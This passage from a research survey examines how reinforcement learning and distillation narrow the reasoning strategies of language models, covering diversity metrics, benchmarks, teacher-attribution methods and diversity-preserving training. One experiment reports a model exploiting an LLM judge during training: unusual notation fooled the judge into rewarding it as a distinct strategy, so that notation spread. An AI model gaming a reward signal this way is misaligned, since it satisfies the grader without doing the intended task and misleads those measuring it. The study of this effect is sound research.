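To see whether people could apply this definition, the researchers recruited 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees and collected two independent labels for each of 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. The researchers judged that the two solutions used the same approach in half of the pairs. The two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so the boundary between approaches is much less clear in those subjects.

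The researchers settled the disagreements themselves and then tested GPT-5.2 as a judge. It matched the final labels on 85% of the pairs. It differed from the annotators on only 2 of the 64 pairs they had agreed on, so it matched the researchers' ruling on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs. The judge seems reliable in clear cases, but its decisions in borderline cases deserve little weight.

Many problems have only one reasonable method, so the test set also needed filtering. GPT-5.2 proposed four plans for each problem, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tried to follow them. Lee and colleagues kept a problem only if at least three plans led to a correct answer and the judge considered them distinct. About a third of the training problems in MATH passed, and 469 of these became the test set. Nearly half of the problems in OlympiadBench passed too, but only 9 of the 1,319 school word problems in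 GSM8K did, so by this standard there is little range of strategies for training to narrow on such problems.

### Strategies lost while problem coverage grows

Lee and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH for 100 steps. They then sampled 64 solutions to each of 150 problems from the test set, kept the correct ones and had the judge sort them into groups. If there are c correct solutions and n_i of them use strategy i, the expected number of strategies in N correct samples is

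sum over strategies of [1 − C(c − n_i, N) / C(c, N)]

Each term is the chance that N correct solutions picked at random include that strategy. Suppose all 64 solutions are correct and three strategies account for 56, 6 and 2 of them. With N = 16, the terms are 1, 0.84 and 0.44, for a total of 2.28. If the three strategies were about equally common, the total would be almost 3. Strategy coverage therefore falls when a model uses a strategy less often, even if the model never stops using it.

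The table shows strategy coverage in 16 correct samples, alongside pass@32 on OlympiadBench. The methods in the last three rows add a reward for diversity.

| Training | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: strategy coverage | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: strategy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 60.30 | 2.302 | 66.52 | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 64.44 | 1.786 | 71.70 | 1.761 |
| DQO | 63.85 | 1.853 | 66.20 | 1.508 |
| DIVER, text | 65.93 | 1.519 | 72.19 | 1.524 |
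| DIVER, equations | 66.67 | 1.884 | 71.11 | 1.573 |

The larger model shows the same divergence after GRPO as the smaller one. Strategy coverage fell by 22% in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one.

The smaller model's loss of coverage is well supported. Over three training runs with different random seeds, GRPO's coverage averaged 1.707 with a standard deviation of 0.091, far below the base model's 2.302. Coverage also fell with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, from 2.129 to 1.791. The evidence for the larger model's loss of 0.195 is much weaker, because the loss comes from a single run and is only about twice the smaller model's standard deviation across seeds.

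Lee and colleagues chose the 150 problems so that every version of the smaller model, including the base model, had at least 16 correct solutions out of 64. This makes the strategy counts comparable but limits the finding to problems the base model already solved at least a quarter of the time. Training could affect the range of methods differently on problems the model rarely solves.

The loss also came early. At 128 problems per step, 100 steps make fewer than two passes over MATH's 7,500 training problems. Yue et al. and Yuan et al. saw pass@256 fall over 20 or more passes. In a 200-step run, GRPO's strategy coverage dropped to 1.450, but its pass@32 was 63.70, still above the base model's. Strategies can thus disappear well before pass@k reflects the loss.

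### Rewarding variety

DQO and DIVER were designed to prevent this kind of narrowing. DQO rewards a group of answers for having embeddings that point in different directions. One version of DIVER gives a correct answer a bonus for sharing little wording with the other answers in its group, and another gives it a bonus for containing equations the others lack.

Neither method preserved the base model's strategy coverage. In the smaller model, average coverage over three seeds ranged from 1.61 to 1.75, too close to GRPO's 1.71 to show a difference. In the larger model, all three variants scored below GRPO, though again in single runs. The ranking also depended on the judge. The equation-based version of DIVER had the highest strategy coverage of the trained 3-billion-parameter models when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but the lowest when Claude was.

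DIVER rewarded variety in wording, and the model's solutions did become more varied in this way between steps 25 and 100. But 80.6% of the increase came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

An alternative is to reward different strategies directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which grouped each problem's correct rollouts by approach during training. In one version, each rollout in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n. The total bonus for eight rollouts would be 2.83 if they all used the same approach, 3.65 if they split seven to one between two approaches, and 4 if they split evenly, so the bonus favored using the two equally often.

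A rollout gets the same bonus whether the judge separates it from the others correctly or by mistake. If unusual notation leads the judge to put one of eight substitution solutions in its own group, that rollout's bonus rises from 0.35 to 1, and training makes the notation more common.

The results fit this explanation. Lee and colleagues tried three bonus formulas on the 3-billion-parameter model. Strategy coverage was only 1.43 to 1.50 according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, compared with 1.79 after ordinary GRPO. It was 1.66 to 1.79 according to the Qwen judge. GPT-5.2's counts had been higher than the Qwen judge's for the base and GRPO models, so training against the Qwen judge reversed the difference between the two judges. With the 1/√n bonus, strategy coverage was 18% below the base model's level according to the Qwen judge and 38% below it according to GPT-5.2.

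The bonus did little to increase even the quantity it rewarded. By the Qwen judge's count, the best of the three models scored 1.79, against 1.70 for GRPO. The experiment covers one small model and one training judge, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit.

### Solutions that a program can tell apart

For some tasks, a program can both check an answer and identify which of the valid solutions it is, so there is no need for a judge that could be misled. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of five such tasks, each with 128 test problems at every level of difficulty.

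| Task | What counts as a different solution | Average number of listed solutions, easiest level |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that no neighbouring points match | A different colouring | 6.3 |
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | A different expression, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Write a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
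| MathIR: choose operations that solve an equation for x | A different sequence of intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan: choose ingredients that meet dietary limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 |

To measure variety separately from accuracy, d'Aliberti and colleagues use pairwise correct-mode diversity:

1 − Σq²

Diversity is 1 − Σq², where q is the share of a model's correct answers that use a given solution and the sum runs over all solutions. It equals the chance that two randomly drawn correct answers use different solutions. If the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the sum of squares is 0.54 and the diversity is 0.46. If training changes the shares to 95%, 5% and 0%, diversity drops to 0.095.

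Pairwise diversity gives little weight to rare solutions. Suppose a model uses one solution in 99% of its correct answers and another in 1%. Its pairwise diversity is 0.02, but 16 correct samples would include the rare solution about 15% of the time. A low score therefore shows that one solution dominates, but the model may still produce others.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each task with GRPO, with the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO), and with MaxRL. They ran each of the 15 combinations with five seeds. Average diversity fell in 14 of them. On the Python task, the model had originally solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, and after Dr. GRPO it did so on as few as 22.

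The comparison could exaggerate the losses, because a problem counts towards the average only if the model answers it correctly at least twice. The averages before and after training may therefore cover different problems. If a model learned to solve some new problems in just one way each, its average diversity would fall even if it still solved the old ones in as many ways as before. The Python counts are less open to this objection, because learning to solve new problems could not reduce the number of problems the model solves in several ways.

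Raising the sampling temperature did little to bring the other solutions back in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model. d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled at temperatures of up to 2.0 from versions trained with Dr. GRPO, and diversity never rose above 0.021 on the four tasks with enough correct answers to measure it. On the fifth, the Python task, all five runs had ended with the model writing identical text every time it saw a given problem. This collapse is much more drastic than a preference for one method, so results from this model may not be typical of larger ones.

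### Very capable models with few solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven far more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the three easiest levels. Together these models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but their average diversity was only 0.232. The most varied model with fewer than two billion parameters scored 0.570, although it answered only 27.3% of its questions correctly.

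GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time. On average, its eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 distinct colourings. With 512 attempts on each of 32 problems at the same level, it still found an average of only 1.72. On the Python task, where that level has about 355 valid solutions per problem, it found 1.34.

However, repeating an answer is not necessarily a sign of narrow reasoning. One ModeBench problem asks for the missing colours of three points on a partly coloured graph, using the numbers 1 to 3 as colours. The four valid answers are 113, 131, 313 and 331. A solver that takes the points in order and gives each the lowest colour allowed will always answer 113. It could answer 331 with the same procedure by giving each point the highest colour allowed. Different choices of ingredients in PantryPlan, or of divisors in the Python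 task, may likewise come from the same method. Differences in Countdown and MathIR are closer to differences in method, because the checker in those tasks compares routes to a result.

The prompts also ask for a final answer without an explanation, so ModeBench measures the variety of submitted answers and leaves out alternatives that a model considered in its reasoning.

Some of the repetition comes from the prompts. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed hints about the order of operations from the harder MathIR problems, the number of distinct solutions among eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by almost 0.9. With the original wording, the model had found about one distinct solution per problem, even with 512 attempts.

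The scores also don't show which kind of training made these models so repetitive. Their developers combine several kinds of training, and nobody has run ModeBench on the models before and after each stage. The low scores could come from reinforcement learning, imitation, other training or the task itself. Only the experiments with small open models isolate an effect of RLVR.

### Where in a solution the narrowing occurs

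When a strategy disappears from a model's samples, the model may have stopped choosing it or become unable to carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these possibilities using Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution, including those a model never finds.

The numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can be combined to reach the target 24 in several ways. The solutions 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7) both begin with "4 ×", while 7 × (9 − 5) − 4 begins with "7 ×". Zhou and Li call the first number and operation the solution's entrance. The chance of solving a problem through a given entrance is the chance of choosing that entrance multiplied by the chance of finishing correctly from there.

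They studied their own PPO training run and a public series of checkpoints from a GRPO run, both on models with 3 billion parameters. At each checkpoint they sampled 320 answers per problem and calculated what share of all valid solutions appeared among them.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
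| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

In both runs, accuracy rose between the early and late checkpoints while the share of solutions found fell, even though higher accuracy gives a model more correct samples in which different solutions could appear. The PPO model's share fell even on the 58 problems that it solved at both step 50 and step 275, from 56.4% to 28.6%.

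Zhou and Li, however, measure the 67% loss they report for PPO from step 50 rather than from the base model. The base model had found even fewer solutions than the final one, because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a valid format. PPO therefore first made many solutions accessible and then concentrated on some of them, rather than reducing variety that the base model had already shown.

To find out where the change occurred, Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by their program and measured how probable each part was under an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the log-probability of the entrance fell by 4.50 per token, 16 times the drop of 0.28 per token for the rest of the solution. But the entrance is only about two tokens long, so its total log-probability fell by 8.5, less than three times the total drop of 3.1 for the rest.

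Even this may overstate how much the model's preferences among ways to start a solution changed. The largest drop came at a token that the early checkpoint already gave a probability of only about 0.02%. With three or four numbers to choose from, an ordinary choice of first number should be far more likely than that. The program's phrasing was probably unusual for the model from the start, and training may have made the model even less likely to write that way.

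A second experiment avoids much of this problem. Zhou and Li gave the model an entrance, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let it complete the rest. At step 275 of the PPO run, the model completed a valid solution from the supplied entrance 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose the entrance itself. Some of that difference is automatic, because in the second case the model had to pick the right entrance as well as finish. More informatively, 21.2% is three times the share of possible continuations that reach the target (7.0%) and almost twice the model's own rate at step 50 (11.3%). In the GRPO run, completion from a supplied entrance rose from 13.1% to 18.8%.

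The model thus became better at completing solutions from a range of starting points, but chose fewer of those starting points on its own. The theory left open whether reinforcing one method helps or harms another. In Countdown, practice with the common starting points seems to have helped with the rare ones, presumably because they all need the same arithmetic.

This held even for some entrances that had vanished from the model's samples. The PPO model had used 28 entrances regularly at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied them, the late model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as the early one (47.5%). However, from a broader set of 276 entrances that the late model never used, it finished correctly only 8.7% of the time. The model seems to retain unused abilities mainly when it once used them often.

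Countdown solutions are short, with only about 6 to 10 tokens after the entrance. Longer mathematical solutions leave more room for later mistakes, and no program can list every possible solution. For these problems, Zhou and Li use the first complete calculation in a trace as a rough substitute for the entrance. Across six mathematics benchmarks, RLVR reduced the entropy of this first calculation by 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 41% in a 14-billion-parameter one. The trained models were also more accurate, so some of that reduction could come from fewer mistaken openings.

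One GSM8K problem illustrates such a change. Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he meant to, drops 5 and has 110 left. To find how many he baked last year, one can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50) or solve the equation (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers used the equation.

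Zhou and Li also gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had found but the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. This is weaker evidence that a strategy survived training than the Countdown result, because the model could return to its usual method after the supplied calculation.

DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student had more varied first calculations (entropy 1.24) than the base model (1.06) or the model trained with reinforcement learning (0.74). But the student started from a different base model, one specialised in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

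Countdown allows a more direct test of imitation. Zhou and Li fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model for the public GRPO run, on solutions written by their program. The fine-tuned model found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new problems when trained on one solution per problem, and 76.6% when trained on eight. Another of their fine-tuned models found more of the valid solutions than the last GRPO checkpoint (70.9% versus 26.8%) but had a lower pass@1 (33.3% versus 42.9%). The program had listed every solution, so it could supply several different ones per problem, which a teacher's traces may not do.

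## Whether different models come to reason alike

Training can give each model more strategies and still make a group of models more alike. Suppose three student models each have one way to solve the problem of two numbers that add up to 4. The first substitutes, the second draws the line in the plane, and the third rewrites x² + y² as ((x + y)² + (x − y)²)/2, which equals 8 + (x − y)²/2. If all three then learn from a teacher that uses these methods 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and each copies those proportions exactly, each student will use three methods instead of one, but all three will use the same mix.

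| Three correct solutions | Expected methods before | Expected methods after |
|---|---|---|
| All from one student | 1 | 1.86 |
| One from each student | 3 | 1.86 |

After training, each student's solutions are more varied than before, but the solutions of all three taken together are less varied. It no longer matters which student the solutions come from.

Cui and Pei (2026), however, report in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* that training on a single teacher response per prompt reduces the variation within each student but leaves substantial variation between students. In linear regression, their simplest case, two students fitted to the same teacher outputs are identical, while students fitted to different random outputs differ in proportion to the teacher's noise. DeepSeek's six students could not differ for this reason, because they shared one set of traces.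 Cui and Pei's language models answered ordinary questions and did not learn from long reasoning traces, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

### Marks that teachers leave

If students of one teacher become alike, each should carry some trace of that teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces in students built on GPT-2, a small, old language model. The teachers were five larger models, and the tasks included summarising articles, following instructions and answering questions with a short chain of reasoning.

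Overall similarity between a student's text and a teacher's hardly helped to identify the teacher, but grammar was more useful. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced sentences to their parts of speech and recorded common sequences of four, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb. On a set of common-sense questions, a simple classifier using these patterns named the right teacher 69% of the time, compared with 56% for one using words and short phrases and 20% for guessing. On instruction following, the two classifiers did about equally well (55% and 56%). Sentence patterns reflect at most the style of reasoning, not the strategy.

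Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much clearer results by measuring how training had changed a student. For each candidate teacher, they compute

score = loss of an earlier version of the student − loss of the student

where the loss is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to the candidate's answers. Suppose a student's loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.20 to 0.90, and its loss on B's falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The student still finds B's text more natural, but it has moved much further towards A (0.30 against 0.05), so the method names A.

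In controlled tests with four candidate teachers, the method identified the right one for all 19 students. Rawat and colleagues had trained each student on one set of mathematics prompts and tested it on another, so the teacher's influence was not limited to memorised solutions. Six of the students had learned from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The six measures of text similarity or likelihood that did not use the earlier version failed to identify the teacher of any of these students.

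By ordinary measures, these students resembled some other model more than they resembled their own teacher, even though training had clearly moved them towards the teacher. A method can therefore identify a student's teacher perfectly even when the student has moved only a short way. Near-perfect identification is evidence that the teacher influenced the student, but researchers have to measure separately how similar the models have become.

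The same method suggests that some well-known teachers are related. QwQ-32B was the teacher for Kim and colleagues' reasoning-only student. When Rawat and colleagues tested candidate teachers for QwQ-32B itself, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match. This evidence is statistical and doesn't prove that QwQ-32B's developers trained it on R1's outputs. But if they did, students of R1 and students of QwQ-32B would be less independent than they appear from having different teachers.

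### Following the teacher sentence by sentence

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to locate a teacher's influence within a trace. After a distilled model solves a problem, they split its output into sentences and feed the text to the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. For each model, they compute a sentence's probability as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, taking each token's probability given all the text before it.

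Comparing the three probabilities sorts the sentences into four types. The numbers below are invented, but the thresholds are ones Liu and colleagues used. Differences of up to 0.10 count as negligible, and a sentence is attributed to the teacher or the original student only if their probabilities differ by more than 0.15.

| Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Type of sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
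| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Comes from the teacher |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Comes from the original student |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Shared by all three |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Already in both, boosted by distillation |

Liu and colleagues applied this to two students of DeepSeek models and to LIMO-v2, a model trained on only 800 examples from several teachers. The test problems came from AIME 2024 and GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, more than 70% of the sentences at a given position either came from the teacher or were boosted. In the two DeepSeek students, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences in incorrect ones. Distillation had evidently also strengthened some of the students' own habits, including unhelpful ones.

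Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a trace. Liu and colleagues give two reasons. The original student could not properly produce the marker that opens the reasoning, and many early sentences analyse the question and plan the next steps, which may be a habit of the teacher. The second reason is of more interest here because Zhou and Li found that reinforcement learning narrows the range of Countdown solutions mostly at the start. If a teacher has most influence at the point where a student chooses its approach, students of that teacher could come to make the same choices.

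In DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, almost everything after about 4,000 tokens also counted as coming from the teacher. This may overstate the teacher's influence, because the student's base model handles only about 4,000 tokens well. Beyond that point, the base model may assign a low probability to any sensible sentence, and the method would then count sentences that any competent model might write as the teacher's.

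Liu and colleagues measured how far a distilled student's sentence probabilities differed from its teacher's on familiar and new problems. The difference was small on the teacher's solutions to the training problems and slightly larger on its solutions to new problems. On the student's own solutions to new problems, the difference was smaller than on the training data, at least for a student trained on traces chosen to contain many teacher sentences. The student therefore did not revert to its pre-distillation behavior on new problems.

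As a check, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-OSS-120B in place of the actual teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Far fewer sentences counted as coming from the teacher, so the resemblance was at least partly specific to R1 rather than common to all strong reasoning models.

But each comparison takes the preceding text as given. Suppose a distilled student begins the problem of two numbers by drawing a line in the plane. R1 will probably give the next geometric sentence a high likelihood even if it would have used substitution itself. Two models can therefore agree closely from sentence to sentence and still tend to choose different methods. Averaging over tokens can also hide a single surprising choice, as in Yue and colleagues' perplexity test.

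*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test of the models' internal workings. Attention heads are units in a language model that determine how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts, and some heads repeatedly focus on a few sentences. Hartman and colleagues ranked the sentences in 128 traces by how much attention they received from such heads. They compiled these rankings for the teacher, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, and for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student before and after distillation.

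The correlation between the teacher's and the student's rankings of sentences rose from 0.70 to 0.78 on mathematics problems and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general knowledge questions. The overlap between their top five sentences also grew. In mathematics, it rose from roughly 2.5 shared sentences to 2.9.

Most of the agreement thus existed before the student had seen any of the teacher's traces, presumably because some sentences in a solution matter to any reader. The test also did not include a student trained on another teacher's traces, so practice with long mathematical texts from any source might have produced the same increase.

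*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model that learned to repair software from records of Claude's work. The student used every type of action that its teacher used, but less evenly. Its distribution over actions had 0.41 bits less entropy, equivalent to having about a quarter fewer equally common actions. The student may have copied its teacher's repertoire while concentrating on part of it. However, the comparison leaves out the student's base model, and the tools available for a task limit which actions any agent can take.

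### Agreement between reasoning models

Models from different developers can also behave alike. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* when they gave 20 language models choices between gambles. They built the choices from three pairs of gambles and varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether a model saw the odds or a history of past results. They recorded how often each model chose a given option in each version, then computed the correlation between models across all versions.

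The leading models fell into two groups. One contained GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all reason at length, and the other contained conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Correlations were above 0.8 within each group and typically about 0.6 or lower between them.

The reasoning models' choices also closely matched the simple rule of choosing the option with the higher expected payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. A 70% chance of $100 is worth $70 on average, so a model that follows the rule will always prefer it to a certain $60. Any two models that do this calculation correctly will agree, even if one multiplies the numbers and the other imagines a hundred repetitions of the gamble. The models may therefore cluster because they can all do the calculation, and the cluster gives little information about how they reach their choices.

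The comparison by Ge and colleagues also cannot separate the effects of shared training data and shared training methods. The models' developers may have used similar mathematics problems, similar reinforcement learning or text written by one another's models, and any of these could have produced the cluster. Ge and colleagues also compared open models from the same family and found that the versions trained for mathematical reasoning were closer to the payoff rule. But these versions usually differ from their conversational counterparts in both training problems and training methods.

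With the open Olmo 3 models, researchers can come closest to separating the effects of each training stage. Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of reinforcement learning on these models' choices, and suggest that the first stage of supervised fine-tuning caused the split between the reasoning and conversational versions, which share a base model. For the reasoning models, that stage introduced new problems together with two teachers' ways of solving them, so even a clear effect of fine-tuning would not show whether the problems or the teachers' methods were responsible.

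The agreement also seems to depend on the task. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) tested one reasoning and one non-reasoning model from each of five families on studies of how people's existing commitments affect their judgement of arguments. It found no consistent agreement among the reasoning models. Judging a political argument has no equivalent of an expected payoff, so this result fits the idea that the models in the other cluster agreed because they made the same calculation. But some models did not produce enough usable answers for every comparison, and noise alone can lower a correlation.

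*Reasoning Relay* (2025) offers some evidence that model families keep their own reasoning patterns. When Gemma-3-1B took over mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-70B a quarter of the way through, accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 60.8% when the Llama model finished its own solutions. But Gemma-3-1B has about one seventieth as many parameters, which could explain the drop even if the two models' reasoning patterns are compatible.

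### Similar compared with what?

Answers to the same question share content whoever writes them, and a dispute about creative writing shows how much this can affect a measure of similarity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.82 for most pairs of models. The researchers describe this as a "hivemind" in which different models independently arrive at similar ideas.

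Random pairs of answers, mostly to different requests, scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.71 look very high. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these random pairs share neither a topic nor a format. They propose a stricter baseline, the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 for these same-request pairs in the answers Jiang and colleagues had collected, depending on how they decided which ideas were different.

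This puts the lower end of the range of similarity between models at about the level expected from different ideas. This baseline doesn't account for the whole effect, because between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. That test compared answers from the same model, so the excess is better evidence of repetition within models than of agreement between them.

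Reading the answers also confirms that they are concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of their own sample of 750 metaphors about time, drawn from 15 models, used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither research group has a matched set of human answers. The models may have converged on a cliché through training, or they may just use it as often as people do.

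Both studies concern open-ended writing, not problem solving, so their results are not direct evidence about reasoning traces. The baseline problem is at least as serious in mathematics, because Lee and colleagues found that correct solutions share much of their text even when their methods differ. A sensible baseline for comparing two models' traces would therefore be the similarity between correct solutions that solve the same problem by different methods.

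Comparing strategies instead of text also requires a baseline, because all competent models will use the same strategy on a problem with one obvious method, whatever their training. The useful measure is how much more often trained models use the same strategy than their base models did.

### A study that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would train copies of several base models from different families in three ways: on traces from a single teacher, on traces from several teachers, and by reinforcement learning alone. All copies of every model would train on the same problems, and the distilled students would see the same number of traces per problem. The researchers would also have to check that the base models had not already learned from one of the teachers, which Rawat and colleagues' work suggests is hard to rule out for recent models.

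The arrangement with several teachers needs two versions. In one, every student learns from the pooled traces of all the teachers. Each student may acquire many strategies, but the students could become as alike as students of one teacher because they all have the same training target. In the other, each student has its own teacher, so the group can keep a wider range of strategies than any single student has.

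For each problem, the researchers would sort correct solutions by strategy and calculate the chance that solutions from two different models use the same one:

agreement between models i and j = sum over strategies of p_i(s) × p_j(s)

Here p_i(s) is the share of model i's correct solutions that use strategy s. In the three-student example, distillation raises agreement between any two students from 0 to 0.46. It lowers the probability that two solutions from the same student agree from 1 to 0.46. Reporting both figures would distinguish models that each have their own narrow method from models that all draw on the same mixture.

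The models trained by reinforcement learning would show how much agreement arises without a teacher. If Lochab and colleagues' theory is right, base models that all prefer substitution should converge on it, while those with no clear preference could narrow to different strategies by chance. Each base model would therefore need several training runs with different random seeds. If students of one teacher agreed more often than both the reinforcement-learning models and the students with separate teachers, the shared teacher would be the likely cause. If all three groups agreed equally often, and more often than their base models, the shared problems would be a more plausible explanation.

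## Training experiments that try to keep several strategies

Comparing finished models can show that reasoning has narrowed, but it rarely shows why. To look for causes, some researchers have changed one part of training and kept the rest the same. If the model then keeps a wider range of strategies, the part they changed probably contributed to the narrowing. This inference depends on a sound control run, and even then the change can compensate for a cause elsewhere.

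For reinforcement learning, the theory suggests changing either the reward, which is the same for every correct answer, or the sampling of rollouts, which trains common strategies more often than rare ones. For fine-tuning, the obvious things to change are the number of passes over the data and the variety of the traces.

### Rewarding a set of answers for its best member

Standard RLVR scores each answer separately, which maximises pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, maximise pass@k instead. Suppose a model samples n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. Now consider every possible set of k answers. A correct answer earns credit for a set only if all the others in it are wrong, because only then does it turn a failure into a success. With yes-or-no rewards, its total credit is the share of all sets in which this happens:

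C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The experiments used 16 answers per problem. With k = 8, a correct answer earns 0.5 if it is the only correct one of the 16, 0.06 if four are correct, 0.0006 if eight are, and nothing if ten or more are. Wrong answers earn nothing.

Training therefore almost stops changing the model on problems that it already solves half the time. Yuan and colleagues' account of overtraining implies that this should protect coverage. But the reward still does not depend on the method, so two correct answers that both use substitution earn as much as one algebraic and one geometric answer. The reward can slow the drift towards one strategy, but it provides no incentive to reverse it.

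Setting k = 1 gives ordinary training, which served as the control. The table shows results on held-out problems, averaged over three training runs, and includes runs with a bonus for randomness (entropy).

| Model and task | k = 1: pass@1 / pass@16 | k = 8: pass@1 / pass@16 | Entropy bonus: pass@1 / pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 | 20.9 / 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 | 48.5 / 58.2 |
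| Gemma2-9B, code | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 | 35.9 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, code | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 | 63.9 / 74.3 |

Training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by 1.6 to 3.8 points. The entropy bonus lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 much less, so the benefit doesn't come from randomness alone.

The trade-off disappeared on a harder task, the easier puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a model must infer a rule from examples. Ordinary training stalled, and Gemma2-9B found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles over the whole run, compared with 84% when k was 8. On held-out puzzles, pass@1 was 2.0% with ordinary training and 26.7% with k at 8, while pass@16 was 8.2% and 44.5%. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this to better exploration. A model that keeps trying different things is more likely to find the first correct answers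 it needs to start learning.

Another training run used k = 8 for the first 1,500 steps and k = 1 afterwards. The resulting model matched an ordinarily trained one at pass@1 and beat it at every larger k tested. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore depends on when a model explores. However, these experiments did not count how many strategies the models used.

### Spreading probability over correct answers

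Lochab and colleagues target the distribution over correct answers directly. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Here Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is the model's distribution over the correct answers, and u is an even distribution over them. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises unevenness, with τ setting the strength of the penalty. Any positive τ makes the even distribution the only optimum, whereas the standard objective scores all distributions over correct answers equally.

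In practice, UCPO takes the total reinforcement that GRPO would give to the m correct rollouts in a group and divides it differently. The share of rollout i is

(1 − τ)/m + τ × (1/q_i) / (sum of 1/q_j over the correct rollouts)

Suppose four rollouts are correct, two of them are four times as probable as the other two, and τ is 0.5. GRPO gives each rollout a quarter of the total, while UCPO gives 17.5% to each of the more probable rollouts and 32.5% to each of the less probable ones.

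In the proofs, each option stands for a whole strategy, but the algorithm computes q_i from the probability of one particular text, which depends heavily on wording and length. If one of two 1,000-token traces has a 1% lower probability at every token, the whole trace is about 23,000 times less probable. The formula as written would treat that trace as extremely rare even if both traces used substitution. UCPO could therefore promote unusual phrasing.

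The researchers trained three models on 10,000 competition-style problems, without a KL penalty towards the starting model. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The "pass@k reward" is an earlier method with the same aim as Walder and Karkhanis's but a different formula.

| Starting model | GRPO: pass@1 / pass@64 | Entropy-based bonus: pass@1 / pass@64 | Pass@k reward: pass@1 / pass@64 | UCPO: pass@1 / pass@64 |
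|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 41.8 / 74.8 | 40.1 / 75.5 | 35.1 / 77.9 | 39.7 / 78.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 7B | 47.4 / 79.7 | 46.4 / 83.1 | 42.7 / 79.9 | 47.6 / 83.3 |
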